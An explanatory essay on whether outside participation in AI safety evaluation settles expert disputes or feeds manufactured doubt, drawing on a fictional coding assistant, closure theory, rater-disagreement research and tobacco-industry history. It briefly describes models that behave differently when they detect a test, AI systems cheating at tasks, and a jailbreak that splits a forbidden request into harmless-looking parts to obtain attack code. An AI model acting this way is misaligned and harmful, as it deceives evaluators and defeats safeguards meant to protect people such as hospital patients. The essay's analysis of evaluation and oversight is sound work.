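# Does stakeholder participation in AI safety evaluation settle expert disputes or enable manufactured doubt?

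## Who judges whether an AI system is safe, and who else could

AI safety evaluation is the work of finding out whether an artificial intelligence system could cause serious harm, and how likely that is, before and after people start to use it. The companies that build the most capable systems do much of this work themselves. Experts often disagree about the results, and one proposal for handling their disagreements is to let outsiders take part, such as independent reviewers, campaign groups, other companies, users and members of the public. Supporters expect outside scrutiny to expose mistakes and produce decisions that people accept. Critics say a party that gains from delay can use an open procedure to keep a question looking unsettled. Such a party produces what is usually called manufactured doubt, meaning uncertainty created or exaggerated to delay or prevent a decision.

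### An invented release

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, has trained Heron, an AI assistant that writes and runs software. Larkfield wants to open Heron to the public on 1 March. Its safety staff worry most that someone will use Heron to break into a hospital's computers.

Before the launch, the staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their main claim is that Heron is safe enough to offer to the public as a coding assistant, and it rests on three smaller claims. The first is that Heron cannot break into a well-defended network on its own, since it failed in all 300 trial attacks on a mock hospital. The second is that Heron's safeguards block requests that could help a human attacker, as they did for 98% of 5,000 test requests. The third is that if someone gets past the safeguards, Larkfield's monitoring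 detects them in time to cut them off, as it did in a drill in January. Laying out the argument this way lets a critic point to the exact step that fails.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others adopted them later (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. Safety cases for AI tend to start once the model exists and to rest on testers having found nothing wrong with it. Such a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that rubber-stamps a decision someone has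 already made.

Larkfield invites two outside testers to spend ten days attacking Heron. They find that when they split a forbidden request into a dozen harmless-looking ones, Heron writes working attack code in 9 of 40 tries. This is a red-team finding, meaning a flaw or dangerous behaviour that people discover by deliberately trying to make a system fail. It counts against the second claim in the safety case. Larkfield's engineers accept the figure but reply that other public models will write the same code, so Heron adds little to the danger. The testers answer that a safeguard has failed, whatever other models do, and that nobody has checked whether the monitoring would notice a request split this way.

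Someone then has to make the deployment decision, which is whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. Larkfield could launch Heron on 1 March as planned, offer it only to customers it has vetted, or wait for a repair. Choosing between these options requires more than the result of 9 out of 40.

### Who decides in late 2026

In most cases, Larkfield would decide whether an AI system is safe. Developers run their own tests, invite some outsiders to run more, and then make the decision themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

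Outsiders now play a bigger part than they used to. Nonprofits such as METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk, publish their own reports. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the pledge is voluntary and that no law requires outside evaluation. The evaluators work largely on the developers' terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but got only four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at twenty or more.

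Outside evaluators' findings also don't bind anyone. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports from the previous three and a half years and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public and credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the flaws without saying so, but outsiders usually cannot find out whether a finding changed anything.

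Governments also test models, with little more formal power. Britain's AI Security Institute keeps finding vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic then list in their release documents, but it cannot order a company to do anything. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is weaker still. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center had since taken a new name, had no permanent leader, and was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

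The United States also has a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model 30 days before release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). Officials finalised its terms in August but did not release them (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November they declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). So outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, one of several gaps that Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*.

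In one case, in June 2026, the US government went far beyond testing. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives the company's defence that other public models could already do the same things, which is almost exactly what Larkfield argued. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Access returned after nineteen days, once the two sides had negotiated an agreement in private. The government's own testers seem to have examined the model days before the order,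 but Transformer concluded that their work had little influence on what happened. The public argument was mainly about what the workaround meant, not whether it existed, and those who settled it used criteria that the public has not seen.

### Why the experts disagree

One reason is that the tests are new and nobody is sure how far to trust them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from results beyond the particular settings of the test. More complex systems are harder to test. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explained to the Associated Press that an ordinary test of an AI agent that books flights checks whether it booked the right flight, so the agent can pass after making a huge mistake along the way. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used for most comparisons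 of models, usually score one question and one answer at a time. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that such scores provide little information about what happens when people use a system at work or at school over months.

Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a large international review of the evidence. If Heron is such a model, Larkfield's 98% may describe only how Heron behaves in tests. Testing can still produce substantial findings. For example, Mallen thinks there is now pretty strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not doing it in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

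Outsiders also can't see much of the evidence. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessors have mostly the same access as the public. Some of the secrecy is justified. If Larkfield published the dozen requests that make up the attack, attackers could use them. But secrecy also means that two competent people can disagree about Heron because only one of them has read the monitoring logs, and they can't resolve that disagreement by arguing.

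Safety is also hard to judge because many of the outcomes people fear most from AI are rare or have not happened yet, so there is no record of accidents to count. Under a standard rule of thumb in statistics, something that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Larkfield's 300 failed attacks on Heron are therefore consistent with a success rate of 3/300, or one in a hundred, which would mean about 100 successes if people around the world made 10,000 attempts. Even this assumes that real attackers behave like the testers, when real attackers have more time and will try things the testers did not think of. Two experts can therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether 300 clean runs show that the system is safe or are far too small a sample to tell.

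### Five ways to let others in

A forum is any procedure through which people outside the deciding body can submit evidence, objections or judgements. Five kinds come up repeatedly in debates about technology, and they differ a good deal in who may participate, what participants see, and what power participants have.

In invited expert review, a developer or a government picks specialists, who report their findings but don't make the decision. Larkfield's two testers are an example. These specialists may see unreleased models and internal documents, but how much they see depends on who invited them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged staff. The signatories also want evaluators to be free to publish, with limited redactions, and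 to say where they disagree with one another or with the company.

Public red teaming lets anyone try to attack an AI system. Participants normally see only the model's answers, as a user would, and the company decides what to do about the flaws they report. The approach is attractive because a wider range of people test the system. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) estimated that about a billion people were using these systems, in far more languages than any internal team is likely to speak.

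Many governments hold a written consultation before they make a rule. An agency publishes a proposal and a deadline, anyone may send comments, and the agency decides. Commenters work from what the agency chooses to publish, which for a model like Heron would probably not include the test logs.

Multi-stakeholder drafting goes further by giving companies, campaign groups and academics some influence over the wording of a text. They comment on successive drafts, as they did with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they don't necessarily see anyone's confidential evidence, and an official body usually makes the final decision. The process produces a rule that covers many releases rather than a judgment on a single release.

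The organisers of a citizen panel choose a few dozen or more people by lot, so that the group roughly resembles the population. Members spend several days reading briefing papers and hearing from expert witnesses. The organisers and witnesses choose what information members see. Members then write recommendations, which the authority that convened the panel can normally reject.

Participants do not usually make the deployment decision in any of the five. They can give their views, but how much those views count depends on whoever decides.

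The people who speak also have different claims to be heard. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the decision, such as Larkfield, its rivals, the programmers waiting for Heron, and the hospital. Citizens whom organisers pick by lot should be disinterested, meaning they have nothing to gain or lose beyond what everyone has. Outside experts are heard for what they know. One person can fill two of these roles. The hospital's head of computer security, for example, is both a stakeholder and an expert.

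Outside experts can have interests of their own. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessment organisations are small and could become financially dependent on the firms whose products they assess. Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic chose in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses their products without paying for all the computing power, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with staff at those companies. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, told NPR that such overlaps are hard to avoid because anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under review.

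Stakeholders sometimes notice what experts have left out. New York City requires audits of hiring software for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When advocates asked why the law did not cover disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology described this exchange at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), and suggested advisory councils of affected groups as a remedy. Another speaker, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University, said that even when frontline workers and community members take part, they rarely get to shape what evaluators measure.

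### Two rival claims

People who favour participation claim it ends disputes. Outsiders look for faults that the builders missed or preferred not to see. Once others can reproduce a fault, the builder has to answer it. People who have had a fair hearing are also more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. Suppose Larkfield repairs its safeguards, and the two testers repeat their forty attempts and none succeeds. That dispute is then over, or nearly so, and a hospital that followed it has a better reason to trust Heron than Larkfield's word.

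The opposing claim is that participation gives interested parties a place to prolong doubt. A forum open to everyone has to consider everyone's objections, and each one takes time to answer. With a technology this new, there will always be another real uncertainty to raise. A rival that wants to delay Heron's launch can keep asking for more studies. Larkfield can do the same after the launch if it wants a regulator to drop a proposal to restrict Heron. In both cases, the delay favours the party that prefers the status quo.

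Both claims can be true, because they can apply to different forums. Stalling is much easier in an open call for comments on whether Heron is "safe", with no deadline and no agreed test, than in a ten-day review by people who can rerun the experiment.

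## What it means to settle an expert dispute

Suppose Larkfield's release committee argues for a week about the testers' 9 successes in 40 tries, then votes four to three to launch Heron on 1 March. The launch goes ahead and the minority stops objecting, so the dispute has ended. But the vote gives nobody a new reason to think Heron is safe, and the three who lost may still be right.

Scholars who study scientific disputes call the end of a dispute closure. Much of their vocabulary comes from Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific controversies* (1987), a collection of essays on disputes such as whether the supposed cancer drug Laetrile works and whether nuclear power is an acceptable source of energy. It also covers the American Psychiatric Association's referendum of its members on whether homosexuality is a disorder. A referendum can end such a dispute, but it is a questionable way to determine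 whether something is a disease.

### Five ways for a dispute to end

In the book's opening chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp complains that the ordinary word "closure" doesn't distinguish a final resolution from an ending that stops short of one. He separates five senses of the word, any of which could apply to Heron. Vallverdú (2005) lists and explains them in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*

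Closure by sound argument happens when evidence or reasoning shows which side is right. For example, Larkfield and its testers could settle whether the company's monitoring detects split requests by sending forty of them past it and counting the alarms. Closure by consensus requires only that the parties agree they know enough to stop, even though nobody has a decisive argument. This happens when Larkfield's staff and the testers all accept 300 failed attacks on a mock hospital as enough evidence.

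Procedural closure comes when people follow steps they set in advance, like the committee's vote. Vallverdú adds that whether everyone involved accepts the result is a separate matter. Closure by negotiation is a bargain that gives each side enough of what it wants. Larkfield might agree with a regulator to sell Heron only to vetted customers, and the US government and Anthropic ended their dispute over Fable 5 with a private agreement in 2026. A dispute can also die a natural death because people lose interest. AI disputes are especially prone to this because developers replace their models quickly. If Larkfield retires Heron in the autumn, few people will still argue about whether it was safe in March.

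Ernan McMullin, another contributor to the 1987 book, distinguishes three ways a dispute can end. It reaches resolution when evidence and reasoning end it, and closure when something else does, such as a new law or a court ruling. The third is abandonment, often because the opponents have died. It is less confusing to follow Beauchamp and use closure for every kind of ending, and to keep resolution for closure reached because the evidence and arguments justify one answer.

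Only closure by sound argument, among Beauchamp's five types, is always a resolution. Consensus is harder to classify, because people can agree for good reasons or because they are tired. Philosophers have a related debate about "deep" disagreements, which Robert Fogelin thought rational argument could not resolve. Richard Feldman replied that people can resolve them in the same way as everyday disagreements. Henderson (2020) answers in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* that Feldman relies on a fairly superficial idea of resolution, and that Fogelin meant something more substantial.

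### Closed without an answer, answered without closure

Vallverdú's main case is saccharin, an artificial sweetener that people argued about for more than a century. Several European governments banned it, partly to protect their sugar industries. They allowed it again when sugar ran short during both world wars, with new bans between the wars. Each decision closed the matter for a few years, but the sugar supply had changed much more than the evidence about saccharin.

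A more recent sweetener, cyclamate, shows how a closure can look like a resolution from outside. The US Food and Drug Administration banned cyclamate in 1969 after experiments on rats. Within 72 hours, Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow, without having run any tests of their own. Vallverdú calls this mimetic closure, meaning that one authority copies another's conclusion and takes the science behind it for granted. The experiment behind the ban had used a ten-to-one mixture of cyclamate and saccharin, as in diet drinks, so it did not test cyclamate alone. Spain went on selling it. Governments could easily copy one another on AI, since few of them can test a frontier model themselves. If five countries approved Heron because a sixth had, Larkfield could point to six approvals that all rested on one country's evaluation.

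A forum can likewise close a dispute without settling the technical question. An agency could propose a test that every AI coding assistant must pass, receive 900 comments, reply to them and issue the rule on the promised date. Companies would then know what they have to do, which is very useful, but whether the test measures anything dangerous might be as unclear as it was before the comments. The sociologist Allan Mazur, whom Vallverdú also discusses, counts a public controversy as closed once a political position has been reached, whether or not the scientists have resolved their part of it.

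Disputes also stay open in public after the experts have largely resolved them. In a January 2015 Pew Research Center comparison, 87% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought that climate change is mostly due to human activity, against 50% of American adults. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, an essay by a philosopher of science in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes many such gaps to scientists and the public asking different questions. For instance, large vaccine studies count side effects across a population, but a hesitant parent wants to know whether their own child is unusually vulnerable, which those studies don't show.

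Secrecy makes disputes about AI harder to settle. Suppose the test of Larkfield's monitoring goes well and convinces the testers. The hospital still cannot see the logs and has to take the testers' word for it, so everyone outside has as much reason to argue as before.

### Facts, thresholds and values

Experts who disagree about whether to release Heron may be disagreeing about a fact, such as whether the monitoring catches split requests or whether other public models write the same attack code. Better tests and wider access to evidence help settle these disagreements, and outsiders with the right skills can contribute a lot.

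They may instead agree on every result but disagree about the evidential threshold, which is how much evidence a claim needs before people accept it or act on it. The argument over whether Larkfield's 300 failed attacks are enough is an example. Running the same test again would not show who is right, because they disagree about when to stop testing.

Experts may also disagree about values. Programmers would gain from Heron, and hospital patients would bear much of the risk. No laboratory can measure how much inconvenience to programmers is worth a small reduction in danger to patients. The *Proxy Politics* essay describes a food co-operative in Indiana whose members disagreed about genetically modified crops. Many of the biologists among them saw genetic modification as a way to grow more food with fewer chemicals, while other members wanted a ban. The essay argues that people in this controversy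 mostly disagree about whether to treat food as a commodity, and that better safety tests would do nothing to resolve that disagreement.

Real disputes usually involve more than one kind of disagreement. McMullin sorted controversies into those about facts, theories, principles and combinations of these, and Vallverdú objects that the pure kinds rarely occur. Separating the parts of a dispute is still useful, because a forum that orders more testing to settle an argument about values will waste time.

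### Inductive risk

Thresholds and values are connected. Any conclusion that goes beyond direct observation could be wrong in two ways. Larkfield could accept that Heron is safe when it is dangerous, or reject that claim when it is true. Philosophers call the risk of harm from these errors inductive risk. Some, such as Heather Douglas, argue that how much evidence people demand should depend partly on how bad each error would be. If wrongly releasing Heron could shut down a hospital and wrongly delaying it would inconvenience some programmers, the claim that Heron is safe needs strong evidence.

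*Proxy Politics* applies this idea to a dispute about past temperatures. In the late 1990s, the climatologist Michael Mann and colleagues published a hockey-stick-shaped graph showing a thousand years of fairly flat temperatures followed by a sharp recent rise. Steven McIntyre and Ross McKitrick criticized its statistics in 2003 and 2005. Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann replied in 2007 that the critics had guarded only against accepting an inaccurate reconstruction and had ignored the risk of rejecting an accurate one. The essay argues that the critics feared the cost of needless climate policy, while the climate scientists feared the harm from doing too little. That would explain their different standards of proof, but the essay infers the critics' fears partly from their careers and affiliations, which are weak evidence of motive.

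A calculation shows how two careful people can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. Let *p* be the chance that a release causes serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit of the release, in the same units. Release is justified when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is less than *B*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the highest risk worth taking, *p*\* = *B*/*L*.

Two assessors, Imran and Ruth, agree that *p* is 1% and *B* is 10. Imran puts the loss at 500, which gives a threshold of 10/500, or 2%. Since *p* is below that, Imran would release the system. Ruth puts the loss at 5,000, which gives a threshold of 10/5,000, or 0.2%, so Ruth would hold it back. The expected loss is 5 by Imran's figures, half the benefit, and 50 by Ruth's, five times the benefit.

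Further tests that confirm *p* = 1% will not settle this. Ruth and Imran would agree on the release only if new evidence moved *p* below 0.2%, where Ruth would also release, or above 2%, where Imran would also hold. Between those values, their disagreement about the release can persist even if they interpret every experiment the same way.

They will also ask for different amounts of testing. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, Imran needs about 150 trials without a failure to be confident that the risk is under 2%, and Ruth needs about 1,500 to be confident that it is under 0.2%. This assumes that each trial samples *p* directly, which tests of AI systems rarely do. Larkfield's 300 clean runs would be twice what Imran needs and a fifth of what Ruth needs. Anyone who didn't know how large a loss Ruth had in mind might easily think she was stalling when she asked for more trials.

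Ruth and Imran should still find out why their losses differ by a factor of ten. Perhaps Ruth expects a break-in to close an emergency department for a week, and Imran expects it to take an hour to fix. That is a factual disagreement that a hospital's head of computer security could probably help with. If they expect the same events but care about them differently, the hospital can tell them what patients fear, but no expert can tell them the correct value of *L*.

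Assessors could try to stay out of such questions by reporting *p* and leaving *L* and *B* to whoever makes the decision. This division of labour is sensible but not perfectly clean, because somebody had to decide whether the 1% should count a trial in which Heron entered the mock network but never reached a patient's record. People who worry more about missing a danger will tend to count it. Even so, writing down the three numbers separately shows which one is in dispute. If none of the numbers changes, the forum will need a default rule for disputes still open at the deadline.

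### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The best recent evidence on how far AI safety experts can differ comes from mental health. Developers often hire clinicians to score a chatbot's answers, then use the scores to train the model or judge whether it is safe. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether such scores agree. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, producing 360 answers.

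Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand they spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and practising on other examples. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each of them for up to an hour.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and by the convention they used, anything below 0.40 is poor. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and negative when it is worse.

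| What the psychiatrists scored | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
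| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All scores together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Every figure for a single rater is poor. The psychiatrists also disagreed more where mistakes could be fatal. Their scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD.

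A low intraclass correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the raters seriously disagreed, because it also falls when the answers are all about equally good and there is little real difference to detect. The typical gap of half a point on a five-point scale also seems small. The disagreement is clearer in the scores for boundaries, which rated how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and sent people to professional help. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

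The interviews showed why. C gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was content if the answer did not pretend to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional. Both had understood the instructions but wanted different things from a chatbot.

Averaging hides this disagreement. A's 4 and C's 2 average 3, which on the study's scale describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, though neither psychiatrist judged the answer that way. A developer who sees only the 3 can't distinguish it from a 3 on which everyone agreed. Extra raters would cancel out random slips but not a split between two schools of thought. Two raters like A and one like C would average 3.3, and one like A with two like C would average 2.7, so whoever chooses the panel partly determines the score. According to Stanford's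 *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting and reported that opinions on safety, empathy and correctness again split almost evenly.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about principles and that more discussion would not remove it. One of the psychiatrists said in an interview, "There's no blood test for a good response." But the conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Whether an explicit reminder makes people more likely to seek help is a factual question that a trial could answer, even if A and C still had different priorities afterward. The researchers also appear to misread C's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that C saw more danger than the others. A 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm, so C seems to have found the answers less harmful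 than A and B did. Finally, the study used three psychiatrists trained in the United States, who each scored every answer once, so it can show that such splits happen but not how common they are.

Clinicians can supply a more usable standard in some settings. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a check of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Experienced clinicians rated conversations through a rigorous coding process, and the automated safety ratings aligned with theirs. Looking for specified unsafe behaviour is a narrower task than judging whether an answer is good, which may be why it went better. Jafari and colleagues warn that if experts discuss their scores for long enough, their agreement may reflect group conformity more than independent judgement. They also expect that including patients, carers and community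 workers would complicate evaluation further. That is no reason to exclude these groups, but organisers who invite them should not expect the scores to converge.

### Agreeing to act while disagreeing

Groups of experts can hide their differences without averaging their views. The philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, studied a panel of American geneticists who had to advise on the largest acceptable dose of radiation. They had to weigh speaking with one voice against reporting accurately how far they disagreed, and worries about their credibility and authority affected the choice. Experts in that position are strongly tempted to announce a consensus. If they do, the public cannot tell whether all the members were convinced or some had decided to keep quiet.

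In AI, this would matter most for a decision like Ruth and Imran's. If a panel that included both of them announced that "experts agree the risk is 1%" and recommended release, the statement would be true but badly misleading. A hospital that shared Ruth's view of the loss would want to know that one assessor would have held the system back.

Beatty and Alfred Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, reply that a group can speak as one without its members all believing the same thing. They propose deliberative acceptance, which builds on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's work on how groups jointly accept a position. Members debate the question, then agree to let one position stand as the group's, while those who still disagree say so openly. On this view, a panel's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion, so a lack of unanimity is no reason to distrust the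 panel. A minority that the others cannot dismiss improves the discussion, and demanding unanimity does harm because it gives the panel a reason to conceal that minority.

Ruth could then accept a release to vetted customers as the panel's position, and the report would record that Ruth put the loss at 5,000 and wanted *p* below 0.2% before a full launch. Larkfield would get a decision, and anyone who later learned more about *p* or *L* would know whether to reopen it. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter similarly ask that evaluators be free to say where they disagree with one another.

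The arrangement depends on why the minority accepts. An evaluator might go along with a release only because they need Larkfield's next contract, and an outsider reading the report would have trouble telling that this was the reason. The arrangement also depends on whether the minority is willing to let the group act. Ruth may be willing because she had a fair hearing and wants a good decision, but a rival of Larkfield's that profits from every week of delay has no such reason to agree.

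## How manufactured doubt differs from honest dissent

Ruth wants about 1,500 clean trials before she will agree to a full launch of Heron. Larkfield's rival could make the same request in the same words, because each extra week of testing keeps Heron off the market. Ruth's request is honest dissent, which is disagreement someone expresses because they think the evidence or reasoning calls for it. The rival's request would be manufactured doubt. A reader couldn't tell the two requests apart from their wording, because they differ only in why they were made.

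Doubt is manufactured when its purpose is to delay or prevent a decision, even if the uncertainty is partly real. The people who voice it may be sincere, if those who pay them or spread their work want the delay. Proving that doubt was manufactured requires evidence of what the organisers knew and wanted, and the best such evidence comes from American cigarette makers.

### What the cigarette makers knew

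In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to growing public worry about smoking, and hired a public relations firm. The following January they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. For more than forty years, the industry maintained that cigarettes were not injurious, that nobody had proved smoking causes lung cancer, and that more research was needed. This history comes from the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the appeal ruling in a racketeering case that the federal government had brought ten years earlier. The trial lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits, many of them internal company papers.

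By the time of the Frank Statement, the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to the trial judge's findings cited in the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. A brief is one side's argument, but the companies' own lawyer had told the appeal judges that the companies were not challenging any finding of fact. Over the following decades, the companies' research made them more certain that smoking causes disease. They accepted this internally while denying it in advertisements and press releases.

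They also paid for a great deal of science. John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm, persuaded the executives that supporting science would be better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they set up a research committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Company lawyers directed some of the projects and designed them to produce favourable results, which the industry cited as the work of disinterested scientists. The industry spent more than $600 million on the Tobacco Institute, which represented it publicly. It also created a separate centre for research on secondhand smoke and hid its own involvement.

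The most famous document is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal for cigarette advertisements, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. "Doubt is our product", its author wrote, because doubt was the best means of competing with what the public knew about smoking and disease. This alone does not prove dishonesty, because somebody at Brown & Williamson may have believed the company's case. The author also wrote that a controversy would let the company put across the "real facts", and a companion document called the link with lung cancer a false conviction. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute was more candid in a 1972 memo, also quoted by SourceWatch. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

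The courts found fraud because executives knew one thing and told the public another. The appeal judges doubted that anyone could prove a company's intent to deceive by adding together what different employees knew. They didn't have to decide that question, because the evidence allowed the trial judge to infer that chief executives and heads of research knew their companies' findings and approved statements that contradicted them. The same distinction would matter at Larkfield. Suppose an engineer writes in a chat that the monitoring misses split requests. It is bad management if a spokesperson who never saw the message tells a regulator that nobody knows, but it is a lie if the chief executive says so after reading it.

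The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt* that a small network of scientists carried the tobacco approach into other disputes. NYU's review of the book names the physicist Frederick Seitz among those recruited by later campaigns. Tobacco firms themselves used the approach in government consultations. David Michaels found similar behavior among businesses facing health rules. Gilbert (2009) writes in *Doubt Is Their Product*, a review of Michaels's book, that these businesses press for every uncertainty to be explored before anyone makes a decision. Science always leaves some uncertainty, so a company that gets its way can delay a decision indefinitely.

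### Four conditions for harmful dissent

A forum that has to decide by a deadline won't have 14,000 exhibits to draw on, so philosophers have looked for signs of harmful dissent that people can check during a dispute. The most influential attempt, Biddle and Leuschner's *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), focuses mainly on climate science and gives four conditions, none of which concerns motive.

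Suppose someone objects to a hypothesis, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. The first condition is that wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science, as it did for smokers. The second is that the research behind the objection violates established standards, such as limits on the risk of error scientists accept.

The third condition is that the dissenting research guards against the producer's loss at the public's expense. A producer loses money if a government wrongly restricts a harmless product, and the public suffers if the government wrongly leaves a harmful one on sale. The fourth is that these two risks fall largely on different people, as when cigarette companies kept the profits while smokers and those around them got the diseases.

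Biddle and Leuschner claim that dissent meeting all four conditions is harmful, but not that all harmful dissent meets them. Suppose Larkfield answers the testers' 9 successes in 40 tries with a new study, in which a second team makes three attempts and none succeeds. Even if the testers' rate of 9/40 is exactly right, three attempts will all fail with probability (31/40)³, or about 47%, so presenting the study as a rebuttal would violate any reasonable standard. The other conditions hold too, since a break-in could be severe, the study protects Larkfield's launch but puts the hospital at greater risk, and Larkfield's owners and the hospital's patients are different people.

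### Why the conditions misfire

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argued in a 2018 book, *The Fight Against Doubt*, that neither these conditions nor any others proposed so far work reliably. Some dissent that nearly everyone considers harmful fails to meet them. For example, denying that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, works against drug companies' interests, so it does not protect producers. Even climate denial is ambiguous, because it hurts companies that sell alternative energy. The condition about standards is hard to apply for a different reason: the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, with one group seeing a signal where the other sees noise.

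In a later paper, *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* ("agnotological" practices are those that produce ignorance), de Melo-Martín (2023) argues that a useful test would have to be reliable and work before the damage is done. Bad faith, the sign most people would look for, fails on both counts. People with bad motives hide them, and large research projects involve many people with different motives. The tobacco industry's motives are well documented, but most of the documents came out long after the harm. *JAMA* published *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of internal papers that came partly from an anonymous source, 41 years after the Frank Statement.

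Outward signs of bad faith are also unreliable. A scientist with a financial interest may be right. Someone who takes a complaint to the public may have done so because scientists would not listen. Pointing out a weakness in a study is useful even if the critic has no better theory. De Melo-Martín adds that the harm from wrongly labeling dissent as bad faith depends on how people respond. Examining the research more closely does little damage, but ignoring or banning it may silence people who are right, especially outsiders who challenge a field's shared assumptions.

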